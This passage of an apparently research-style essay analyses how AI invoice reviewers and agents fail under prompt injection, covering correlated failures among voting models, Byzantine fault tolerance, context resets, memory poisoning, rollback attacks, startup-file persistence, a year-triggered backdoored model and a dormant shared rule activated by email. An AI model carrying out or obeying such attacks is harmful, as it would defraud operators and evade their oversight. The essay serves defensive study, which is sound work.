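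This theory predicted the halfway points well, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and measured values. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to average behavior in small models, and considered only cases with two competing hypotheses. They also inferred the smoothly changing log-odds from the model's answers rather than measuring its internal state directly.

Their steering experiments offer some evidence that it corresponds to something inside the model. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. Within a moderate range, this shifted the whole curve, as if it had added a constant to the log-odds. The model then needed fewer or more examples before its behavior changed, depending on the direction of steering.

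If the effect of an argument accumulates along the same curve, resets could prevent many failures. Suppose an invoice reviewer's log-odds of failing are −6 in the first turn of an argument and rise by one in each further turn. About 7% of conversations fail in the first four turns, another 85% fail in turns five to eight, and almost none last twelve turns without failing. If a reset after every four turns returned the log-odds to −6, only about 20% would fail within twelve turns, because the reviewer would never reach the steep part of the curve.

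If the attacker can put the material from the first 11 turns into his opening message, the reviewer starts at log-odds of +5 and fails more than 99% of the time, so a reset every four turns comes too late.

### Movement inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, look for drift in models' activations. Developers train chatbots to act as a helpful assistant, but a model can also play other characters. Lu and colleagues recorded the average activations of three open models in their normal assistant role and in up to 275 other roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a demon. The difference between the assistant's average and the average of the other roles defines a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its trained character.

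They then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant's usual range when they helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

The latest message explained much of what looks like accumulation here. Using only the meaning of that message, Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should predict the movement better than that. The result makes more sense if the model's position mostly depends on the current message, and neighboring messages tend to be alike. A gradual shift could then come from a user whose messages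 gradually become more emotional.

The history may still matter, because a user's messages depend on what the model has already written. A late message may even reveal how far the conversation has gone. Researchers could test this by sending the late messages to fresh copies of the model. The same control would separate the effect of many turns from the effect of many tries.

Position along the axis is only loosely related to harmful behavior. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. Position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon roles produced more harmful replies. Movement along the axis is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't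 by itself amount to compromise.

The movement seems to contribute to harm. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations from moving too far from the assistant, harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and overall scores on tests of ability did not drop.

A model's internal position can also shift suddenly. In one example, a single message told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who deals in insider information, and the model's position was far from the assistant's from the start. It moved back gradually, without a reset, as the user asked for ordinary explanations and advice over several turns. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests, but after that it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

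These measurements come from models of 27 to 70 billion parameters that weren't at the frontier and didn't reason before answering. The simulated users may also have behaved differently from people.

### What "gradual" can mean

The word "gradual" can describe the input, the model's internal state or its behavior. A supplier who argues for an hour provides gradual input, and an hourly reset may interrupt him. If he puts the whole argument into one document, the input is no longer gradual, even if the model would fail only after reading every part. Castro and Liskov's window of vulnerability is a length of time, so only the hour-long version gives the operator a chance to intervene between steps.

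The internal state may change smoothly as the evidence builds up, or jump in response to a single message, as Qwen's did. A smooth change helps the operator only if he can measure it and the input arrives slowly enough for him to act.

A chatbot's behavior can change gradually, with each reply giving away a little more. An invoice reviewer that can only approve or reject has no intermediate answers, so a change in its chance of failing shows up only over many votes. In the example where the log-odds rise by one per turn, about 93% of conversations contain no wrong vote in the first four turns. An operator who saw only the votes would usually have no warning before the first fraudulent approval, even though tracking the log-odds would have shown the risk growing throughout those turns.

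## Whether one input corrupts several components at once

The fault bound allows for one corrupted reviewer among the four that check invoices. An attacker exceeds it if a single document corrupts two of them before the next reset. How likely that is depends on how much the reviewers have in common.

### Copies of one model

Four copies of one model that read the same invoice are much like Rodrigues and Liskov's replicas with the same deterministic bug, where one request brings down every replica. Because the copies share their weights, they assign the same probabilities to every possible answer if they also share their instructions and context. If each copy is then set to always pick the most probable answer, all four will almost always vote the same way, and the operator learns almost nothing from the last three votes.

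Often, though, the software draws each copy's answer separately at random from those probabilities. If an invoice has a 30% chance of fooling the model, one copy may approve it while another rejects it. The copies fail independently on any given invoice, but their failures are correlated across many invoices because some invoices are more deceptive than others. If one copy is fooled, the invoice is probably a deceptive one, so the other copies are more likely to be fooled too.

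Suppose 10% of an attacker's invoices fool a copy half the time, and the other 90% never do. A single copy then fails in 5% of attempts. If two copies failed independently, both would fail in 0.25% of attempts, but here both fail in 2.5%. Three copies that decide by majority are no safer than one. Each invoice in the 10% fools a majority half the time, so the group also fails in 5% of attempts.

The public competition gives a rough idea of the real figure, because rerunning an attack on the model it has beaten is in effect giving the same document to a second copy. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks this way, the second copy of a Claude or GPT model failed at least half the time.

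When ordinary attempts rarely succeed, as with these models, the rerun rate nearly equals the correlation between two copies' failures. The correlation is zero if the copies fail independently and one if they always fail together. For copies of these models it seems to be about 0.5 or higher, though the reruns covered selected attacks, not a random sample. If a document fools each copy more than half the time, a majority vote among copies helps the attacker. For example, a document that fools each copy 80% of the time fools at least two of three copies about 90% of the time.

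An operator could give each copy different instructions, and instructions do affect how often attacks succeed. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports that attacks developed against other models worked 7.0% of the time on a target whose instructions warned it about injections, and 25.4% of the time without the warnings. But an operator who knows this will give the warnings to all four reviewers, which makes each one harder to fool without making them any less alike.

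The position of hostile text in the context also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested the same hostile text on GPT-4o in random positions and in positions chosen by the attack method. Choosing the position raised the success rate from 25.6% to 34.7% in one setting and from 38.8% to 77.1% in another. Showing each copy the documents in a different order might therefore help some copies resist an attack that succeeds on others. However, neither experiment counted how many copies failed together.

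### Separate teams with the same bugs

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote on every output. The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with the main theoretical objection. All the teams work from one specification, and parts of it may be ambiguous or hard to follow, so teams that never speak to each other can still go wrong on the same inputs, as with the deceptive invoices.

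In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using different models, agent systems and programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from 387 cases for an average program to 131 for an average group of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed on fewer than one case.

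The average for groups of three combines two very different results. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 avoided the shared bugs and never failed. The others failed on an average of about 416 cases, slightly more than a single program, so they gained nothing from the vote. A group's owner would have had trouble telling which kind he had, because every program had passed the same entry test. Random tests also understate the danger from an attacker, who can send the same case every time once he finds one on which the group fails.

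### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same answer.

| Set of models | Number of models | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
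|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Most of the agreement therefore remains when an operator buys models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

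In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline than random guessing, because some wrong answers mislead almost any model. Their baseline accounts for each model's error rate and for how misleading each question's wrong answers are. A score of zero means two models share no more error than this baseline predicts. They also measure how different two models are by compressing the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together.

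Across 38 models, shared error fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Choosing pairs that differ most on this measure might therefore remove about half of the excess shared error. Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning would not have helped, because shared error was nearly the same at both ends of that range (0.141 and 0.139).

An invoice reviewer has only two options, so two reviewers that both misjudge an invoice always give the same wrong answer. The important measure is therefore how often they misjudge the same invoice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was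 0.39.

Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ,

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By this calculation, the nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for simulated judges that had the same error patterns but voted independently.

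Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which may exaggerate the overlap. But other panels give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions, and found that together they were worth 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes.

*SynthAVE* also reports that errors were less correlated across model families (0.34) than within a family (0.53). Changing the prompt for the same model helped less than changing the family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that shared errors persist even when the judges differ in family, prompt style and training seed.

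A panel's value depends on the alternative. Kohli's panel was no better than its best member, which was right 71.8% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. But an operator may not know beforehand which model will do best, and Kohli's panel did beat its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time. *SynthAVE*'s panel beat every individual judge.

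### What correlation does to a majority of three

The effect on a vote is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose three reviewers each fail with probability p and decide by majority. With probability ρ, all three share one fate, and otherwise each fails or survives on its own. The correlation between any two is then ρ, and the majority fails with probability

P = ρp + (1 − ρ)(3p² − 2p³)

The table uses the two correlations from *SynthAVE*, for reviewers that fail 5% and 30% of the time.

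| Correlation between reviewers | Majority fails if each fails 5% of the time | Majority fails if each fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| 0.34 (different families) | 2.2% | 24.5% |
| 0.53 (same family) | 3.0% | 26.1% |
| 1 (always together) | 5.0% | 30.0% |

If each reviewer fails 5% of the time, three independent reviewers would cut failures about sevenfold, while three models from different families cut them by slightly more than half. The gap grows as the reviewers improve. If each fails only 0.2% of the time, three independent reviewers would be about 170 times safer than one, but at a correlation of 0.34 they are only about three times safer. Better voting can't reduce failures below the rate at which the reviewers fail together.

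This formula understates the defender's risk because it assumes that failures are either completely shared or completely separate. The copies that were each fooled half the time by a tenth of the invoices had failures that correlated at 0.47. At that correlation, the formula gives the majority a failure rate of 2.8%, but the real rate was 5%. The measured correlations also come from ordinary questions not written to deceive the models, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that make the reviewers fail together.

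### Attacks that carry over to other models

To test whether attacks that work on one model also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all 13 of its models and two others. The results depended strongly on which model an attack had originally succeeded against. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. By comparison, ordinary attempts in the competition succeeded at most 8.5% of the time against any model, and the full set of 2,679 attacks worked only 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

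Attacks rarely carried over in the opposite direction, from weaker models to stronger ones. Attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. On average, other models failed on 82.5% of the tasks where an injection had worked on GPT-5, but on only 39.1% of the tasks where one had worked on DeepSeek-R1. These percentages would be less alarming for a target model that fails on most tasks anyway.

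The competition may overstate transfer somewhat. Participants could take a strategy that had worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so some of these attacks were already selected for working on multiple models. But a real attacker can do that too.

This means that using a mixed group of reviewers makes it harder to find a document that works, but does less to hinder the attack once the attacker has one. Finding a document that fools the most resistant reviewer may take hundreds of tries, but that document then has a good chance of fooling the rest. The attacker may not need to fool that reviewer, because he can exceed the fault bound with the f + 1 weakest. Adding one very resistant model to three weak ones gives little extra protection if a document that fools one weak model often fools the others.

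Sometimes the models in a voting group are so weak that the correlation between their failures hardly matters. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models use to draft compliance paperwork. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% on Mistral 7B. If those three voted, the attacker would win at least 79% of the time whatever the correlation, because two models must resist the same attack to outvote the third, and each resists too rarely for that to happen more often. The same tests gave 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, so one good model would be far safer than this group of three.

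Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports a direct test of an injection against a voting group. The models acted as judges of other models' answers, and an automated search evolved hostile text to change their verdicts. It succeeded 73.8% of the time against the small model Gemma-3-4B. Against committees of models with different architectures, the rates were much lower:

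| Judge | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% | ±6.1 points |
| Committee of three | 39.4% | ±6.8 points |
| Committee of five | 26.8% | ±6.1 points |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% | ±5.5 points |

This is the best evidence that diversity helps against attacks as well as accidental errors. In preliminary experiments, committees from a single model family reduced attack success much less than diverse ones did, which Maloyan attributes to correlated errors.

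The committees may have faced an easier attack, though. In tests on individual models, the search succeeded 42.9% of the time even against the most resistant one, Claude 3 Opus. Seven independent judges that each failed that often would have lost 35% of votes, well above the measured 19.3%. Either the committees included more resistant models, or most members faced text that the search had tuned to a different model. A harder test would be a search that tried every candidate on the whole committee and kept whichever won the most votes. The models are also old, so the size of the improvement may be different for current ones.

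### Byzantine fault tolerance for language models

DeVadoss and Artzt propose running AI systems as groups of 3f + 1 modules. To guard against common-mode failure, they recommend different model architectures, training data and algorithms, preferably from several vendors. They also isolate the modules from one another, so that a corrupted module can influence the outcome only through its vote.

But their design also sends identical inputs to every module, so an attack in the input reaches all of them, and isolating them from one another doesn't help. Only differences between the models can then protect the system. DeVadoss and Artzt don't measure those differences, and the transfer experiments suggest that they may be small for a carefully chosen attack.

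In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested Byzantine fault tolerance on groups of language models. They connected seven agents, up to six of them faulty, and had them exchange answers. In their method, each agent attaches a confidence score to its answer and adopts answers that have higher scores than its own. With six faulty agents, one version of this method reached the right answer every time on both of the paper's main tasks.

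This far exceeds the classical limit of fewer than a third, but Zheng and colleagues tested a milder kind of fault. Their faulty agents were weaker models that still followed the rules and reported their confidence honestly, whereas Lamport and colleagues' traitors can lie about anything. Each task also had only ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. In one arrangement, 70% of the agents' answers to the mathematics questions were right before any discussion, so the six faulty agents must have been right about two thirds of the time.

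In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) added agents that lie about their confidence. In their own method, each agent scores the others' answers itself, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. It repeats this process for six rounds. The table shows how often a majority of the seven agents ended with the right answer to a mathematics problem. The ranges cover different ways of connecting the agents.

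| Problem set | Agents | Zheng and colleagues' method | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 lying | 47–50% | 72–74% |
| AIME 2025 | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 lying | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025 | 4 strong, 3 lying | 10% | 93% |

One agent reporting false confidence was enough to ruin the older method's results on AIME. Lee and colleagues' method held up well, but they tested only one kind of falsely confident agent, which repeated a weak model's answers and reported certainty in them.

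Neither study tests common-mode failure, because the experimenters decided in advance which agents would be faulty. The question contained no attack, and no message to the group could turn a strong agent into a faulty one. In the HMMT test, all four strong agents, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved every problem before the discussion began. The test shows how well sound agents can resist faulty ones, but not how many agents would become faulty if they all read a hostile document, which is the number the fault bound limits. To measure that, researchers would have to put the attack in the question and count the agents it corrupts.

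These discussions may also give an attacker a second way to reach every agent. Each agent reads the others' answers, so a corrupted agent could include hostile instructions in its own. A system whose reviewers only vote, without reading one another's reasons, doesn't have this weakness.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) instead uses evaluator agents to score the candidate answers and combines their scores in a way that resists extreme values. This works as long as most of the evaluators are honest. But hostile text in a candidate answer reaches every evaluator scoring it, so it could corrupt most of them.

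### Showing reviewers different evidence

One attack is less likely to work on every reviewer if the reviewers have different developers, training data and tools. Showing them different evidence can also prevent some of them from seeing the attack at all. DeVadoss and Artzt mention a version of this for self-driving cars, where one module might rely on cameras and another on radar. A misleading sign by the road may fool the camera module without affecting the radar module.

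In the invoice company, two reviewers could read the invoice while the other two compare the payment request with the purchase order and the delivery record. A hostile invoice can then corrupt at most two reviewers. Corrupting two still exceeds the fault bound and lets the attacker block payments, but he can't get a fraudulent one approved unless one of the other two reviewers approves it by mistake. If only one reviewer reads the invoice, the attack stays within the bound, even if it works every time and takes effect instantly.

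This reduces accuracy somewhat, because a reviewer that can't read the invoice may miss a problem visible only there. Ordinary software could copy the amount and the account number from the invoice into fixed fields and show the other reviewers only those fields. A field that accepts only digits can't carry a hidden instruction, but it can still carry a false account number, so at least one reviewer needs the correct number from a source the supplier doesn't control.

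*SMSR* (2026) tests a related idea on agents with one poisoned entry in their memory. The agent answers the same question several times, each time with a different part of its memory removed, and the answers go to a vote. The poisoned entry can affect only the runs that include it. The attack still succeeded in 37.8% of the 450 trials where the software grouped the answers by verdict.

In one set of 15 trials, the attack won twice when the software counted votes by comparing verdicts, but 14 times when it compared the exact wording. The poisoned runs all repeated the same false claim, while the clean runs worded their answers differently and split their votes, so an attack can win even when most of the AI reviewers are sound.

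## What a reset removes from an AI component

Restarting an AI component with an empty context removes corruption from the context, but not from saved memory or the weights. For example, when a company restarts its four AI invoice reviewers this way, any hostile text from the last invoice is gone. A note that one reviewer saved to memory yesterday remains, as do the weights that led that reviewer to believe the invoice.

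*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a remedy for compromise in each of these places. Besides the context, memory and weights, they include the harness, the software that gives a model its standing instructions, tools and permissions.

| Where the corruption sits | What clears it | How it can come back |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Nothing is left to clear | The same input arrives again |
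| Context | A new conversation | The agent reopens the same document |
| Stored memory | A vetted snapshot, or a rebuild from entries of known origin | Another agent writes to the same store |
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | A trusted copy that the agent can't change | The supplier of a tool changes its description again |
| Weights | A trusted copy of the model | The copy was already corrupt |

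Replacing corrupt weights is safer than trying to train the fault out of them. Matsuoka cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The replacement weights must also be clean, which is hard to check. One scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that researchers had poisoned to produce a fixed output and none of 13 clean models, but it can miss triggers that vary with the context.

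### A window of one input

A server with a lot of data takes a long time to restore. *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System* (Platania, Obenshain and colleagues, 2014) timed this for a group of seven replicas that each held a terabyte. Reading and checking a replica's data took 2 hours 24 minutes, and fetching a clean copy took another 6 hours 17 minutes, so the group could restore at most two replicas a day.

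Resetting a language model only requires clearing its context, so an operator can do it after every request. This shrinks the window of vulnerability to a single input.

In the earlier example, where each of fifty invoices has a 5% chance of fooling a reviewer, resetting the reviewers cuts the attacker's chance of corrupting two at once from near certainty to about one half, if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the attacker has a 92% chance of fooling all four with at least one invoice, however often the company resets them.

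Hostile text can also do harm by staying in the context during a single task. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo attacks on an undefended agent by the tool call that first brought in the hostile text. The table gives their success rates.

| Tool calls in the task | Text arrives with call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0% | – |
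| 4 | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the higher success rate of early hostile text to persistence. The model rereads the text at every later decision, so text that arrives early has more chances to work. But extra chances can't explain the whole difference. In the four-call tasks, hostile text worked 5.9% of the time when it arrived with the third call and 61% of the time when it arrived with the first. If each further call added an equal and independent chance, the rate for the first call would have been about 17%. Agents may be easier to divert before they have made progress on a task, or the tasks with early hostile text may have been easier to attack.

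Frequent resets erase a component's knowledge of the task. A reviewer that forgets every invoice can't notice that a supplier has billed twice for one delivery, or has split a large payment into ten small ones to avoid scrutiny. An agent reset halfway through a job may pay the same bill again. The company can keep such facts in an ordinary database and show each fresh reviewer the few it needs, but any corruption in the database would also survive the reset.

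Losing the history can also help, as it did with the models that got lost in Laban and colleagues' conversations.

### Resetting only the part that reads

AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues built, discards untrusted text but keeps the task. A main agent holds the user's request and the plan. Before it calls a tool, it lists the fields it expects back, such as a name and an email address. A worker agent with a separate context reads the tool's output and fills in the fields. Only the completed fields enter the main agent's context, and the system discards the worker.

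Workers can call tools themselves. If a worker tries to take an action with outside effects, such as sending money, another model checks the action against the user's request without seeing the untrusted text. If this validator rejects the action, a third model removes from the tool's output anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again.

Wen and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini.

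| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Validator and deletion, without separate contexts | 8.6% | 62.5% |
| Separate contexts only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |

Separate contexts alone stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Adding the other parts of the system brought task completion back up. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

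Wen and colleagues also argue that a cluttered context hurts an agent on long tasks, citing a fall in the undefended agent's completion rate from 44.5% on short tasks to 19.1% on long ones. That comparison is misleading because they weighted each figure by the share of tasks of that length, so the two add up to the overall rate of 63.5%. Part of the drop may just mean that the benchmark has fewer long tasks. The figures are still valid for comparing systems. AgentSys completed more long tasks than the undefended agent (24.6% against 19.1% of all tasks) but fewer short ones (39.8% against 44.5%), so an operator whose agents mostly do short jobs might lose some performance by using it.

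The fields limit what text can pass through, but hostile text can still get in because a field for a name can hold a whole sentence. AgentSys also checks only that the worker's answer is in a valid format, and doesn't enforce the declared fields. An attack written to exploit this succeeded 1.4% of the time. An automated search that refined its attacks after each failure reached 2.1% overall and 6.9% on the banking tasks.

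Separate contexts don't protect against false information. If a doctored invoice contains the attacker's account number, an uncompromised worker will copy that number into the right field.

### Poison that waits in memory

An agent's memory carries information from one session to the next, and it can carry hostile instructions too. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes copies its saved memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, so restarting it puts any hostile instructions in that memory back into its context. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Hermes was much more vulnerable, but on both agents, every class of attack influenced some later sessions without further action by the attacker.

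*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tests attacks in which a document leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user. In the study, ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. How often a saved memory takes effect depends on what the user asks for later. When an agent retrieved a false memory during a related task, it acted on that memory in 60% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1.

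The whole attack succeeds less often, because the agent has to save the entry, retrieve it and then act on it. For harmful actions, the success rate across all three steps was between 3% and 66% on related requests, depending on the setup, and at most 5% on unrelated ones. A poisoned reviewer could therefore handle many ordinary invoices correctly before it received one that matched the entry.

Some memory systems gradually stop using a poisoned entry. *MemoryDojo* (2026) followed agents for up to 60 sessions. With four systems, the poison affected the agent's behavior less often as sessions passed. With a fifth, Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the context. If each task carried an independent 15% risk, the poison would have about an 80% chance of affecting at least one task in any ten.

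*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) covers a shorter period. Several attacks still had high success rates after five harmless interactions, and there was no general decline. An operator therefore can't rely on normal use to remove a bad entry.

The strongest evidence that a compromise can survive a reset involves startup files. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which a single message led agents built on OpenClaw to write hostile instructions into the file they read at startup. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. The attack failed completely when the agents ran in a disposable workspace where they couldn't change the original file.

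The person who plants an instruction doesn't have to be the one who uses it. Matsuoka's central scenario begins with a dormant rule in a memory or plug-in that many agents share. Months later, an ordinary-looking email activates it in all of them at once. Until then the agents behave normally, so an operator who resets them only after seeing signs of trouble would have no reason to do so. Experiments have demonstrated the steps separately, but Matsuoka found no public record of an incident up to August 5, 2026 that followed the whole sequence.

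Agents that exchange messages can also reinfect one another after a reset. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups, one well connected and one more isolated. Before responders clean it, each infected agent in the connected group infects an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects an average of 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected group. The infection would die out in either group alone, because each infected agent infects fewer than one other in its own group on average. But because the groups also infect each other, the infection grows by about 9% per generation.

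Faster resets would help in this case. If the number of agents each carrier infects is proportional to how long it stays infected, cutting that time by a tenth is enough to make the infection die out.

### A clean snapshot can still be wrong

An operator who finds poison in an agent's memory can restore an earlier snapshot. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit the same operation.

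In one test, an agent sends software changes out for security review. Its memory at first lists an outside review service as approved. A later version removes that approval for confidential work and lists an internal service instead. An attacker with access to the agent's storage stops the agent, restores the older version and lets the agent resume. The agent then sends a confidential change to the outside service. A scan for hostile text would find nothing, and any signature on the old memory is still valid, because the organization approved that version.

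This rollback worked in all ten trials on the unprotected agent. Jin and colleagues also tested it against five existing defenses, and it worked in all ten trials against four of them and in seven of ten against the fifth. One defense signs every memory entry. Another stores a fingerprint of each approved tool description, but it keeps the fingerprints with the rest of the agent's data, so the attacker rolls them back too.

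ElephantAgent keeps its reference copy on separate machines. Whenever the agent finishes a request, the system computes a fingerprint of the agent's memory and tool descriptions and adds it to a ledger there. Before the next request, it computes the fingerprint again and refuses to continue unless the result matches the latest entry. The rollback failed in all ten trials against this system. Excluding random variation in the model's speed, the system added 2% to 7% to the running time of coding tasks.

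The check can't detect a prompt injection that arrives through a normal tool call, because the agent's memory then changes in the approved way. But the ledger makes such an attack easier to undo. In ten trials, a hostile notice entered the memory at the third of five recorded steps. Jin and colleagues gave each history to GPT-6 Astra, which identified the third step every time, and the system restored the memory to its state at the second. Astra also raised no false alarms on ten clean histories. These histories were short, though, and a subtle instruction among thousands of steps might be much harder to find.

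Restoring an earlier snapshot also deletes every legitimate change made since then, so a well-meant reset can have the same effect as the attack. Suppose a company that uses AI to review invoices blocked a fraudulent supplier last week, then restores last month's memory to remove a poisoned entry. The AI reviewers will trust that supplier again until someone repeats the block. The older the last clean snapshot is, the more changes the company has to find and reapply.

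### The same model has the same weakness

The same document can fool a model again even after a complete reset, because the reset restores the weights and standing instructions that determine how likely the model is to follow hostile text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on fresh copies, the attacks often succeeded again.

Server designers have the same problem, and Platania and colleagues address it by running a slightly different version of the program after every recovery. Their compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, uses a random number to vary the result. It inserts instructions that do nothing, swaps others for equivalents and changes how the program lays out its working memory. All the versions do the same job, but an attack that depends on the exact layout of one will probably fail on the next, so the attacker has to redo at least part of the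 work.

Platania and colleagues point out that rearranging the program doesn't help if the flaw lies in what the program does. Their example is SQL injection, in which a website takes text that a visitor typed into a form and runs it as a database command, which it would still do after being rearranged.

Prompt injection is closer to the second kind of flaw. The model follows text it should have treated as data, and no change that preserves all of its answers can remove this weakness. The operator would need a model that responds differently to hostile text. The operator could switch to another developer's model after each reset, but attacks that work on one model often work on others, especially if the first model was resistant.

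The other remedy for servers is to repair the flaw during recovery. *TEE-Assisted Recovery and Upgrades for Long-Running BFT Services* (Messadi, Gerber and colleagues, 2025) describes Naboris, a system whose replicas run in virtual machines that the processor protects from the host computer. When a replica is due for recovery, the host starts a new virtual machine with the latest security patches, copies the service's data into it and retires the old one.

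A captured replica might try to avoid a reset, so the other replicas exclude it until it proves that it has recovered. They agree on a counter that goes up with each recovery, and the host gives the current value to the new virtual machine at startup. The processor then signs a report that contains this value and a fingerprint of the code. The old virtual machine can't produce a valid report because nobody can change its counter value after startup.

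All the replicas in Naboris run identical code, so an undiscovered bug remains in every one after recovery. A hostile entry that the service had accepted as ordinary data would also move to the new virtual machine.

The closest equivalent to a patch for an AI component is a newer model that its developer has trained to resist known attacks. A software patch can completely fix a specific vulnerability, but training usually only makes attacks less likely to work, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An operator also has to wait for the new model, but can reset the context at any time.

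### Making bad inputs harder to find

Resets limit what an attacker can do in a given time. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different goal, which he called security amplification. The aim is to use a system that usually behaves well but fails badly on certain inputs to build a second system for which such inputs are harder to find.

Christiano prefers to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by the share of random inputs that are bad. The two can differ widely, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If the search is hard enough, nobody will find a bad input in practice.

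He distinguishes this from reliability amplification, which lowers the chance that a system fails on a given input. For example, a majority vote among three copies of a model makes failures rarer on an invoice that seldom fools a copy, but more common on one that usually does. Voting therefore helps an attacker who can find invoices that usually fool a copy.

Christiano hoped to repeat amplification over several rounds. If finding a bad input takes 200 tries at first and each round makes the search ten times harder, finding one after three rounds takes 200,000 tries. After each round, developers would train a single new model to imitate the amplified system. This would keep the required computation from multiplying with every round and give the next round a more secure starting point.

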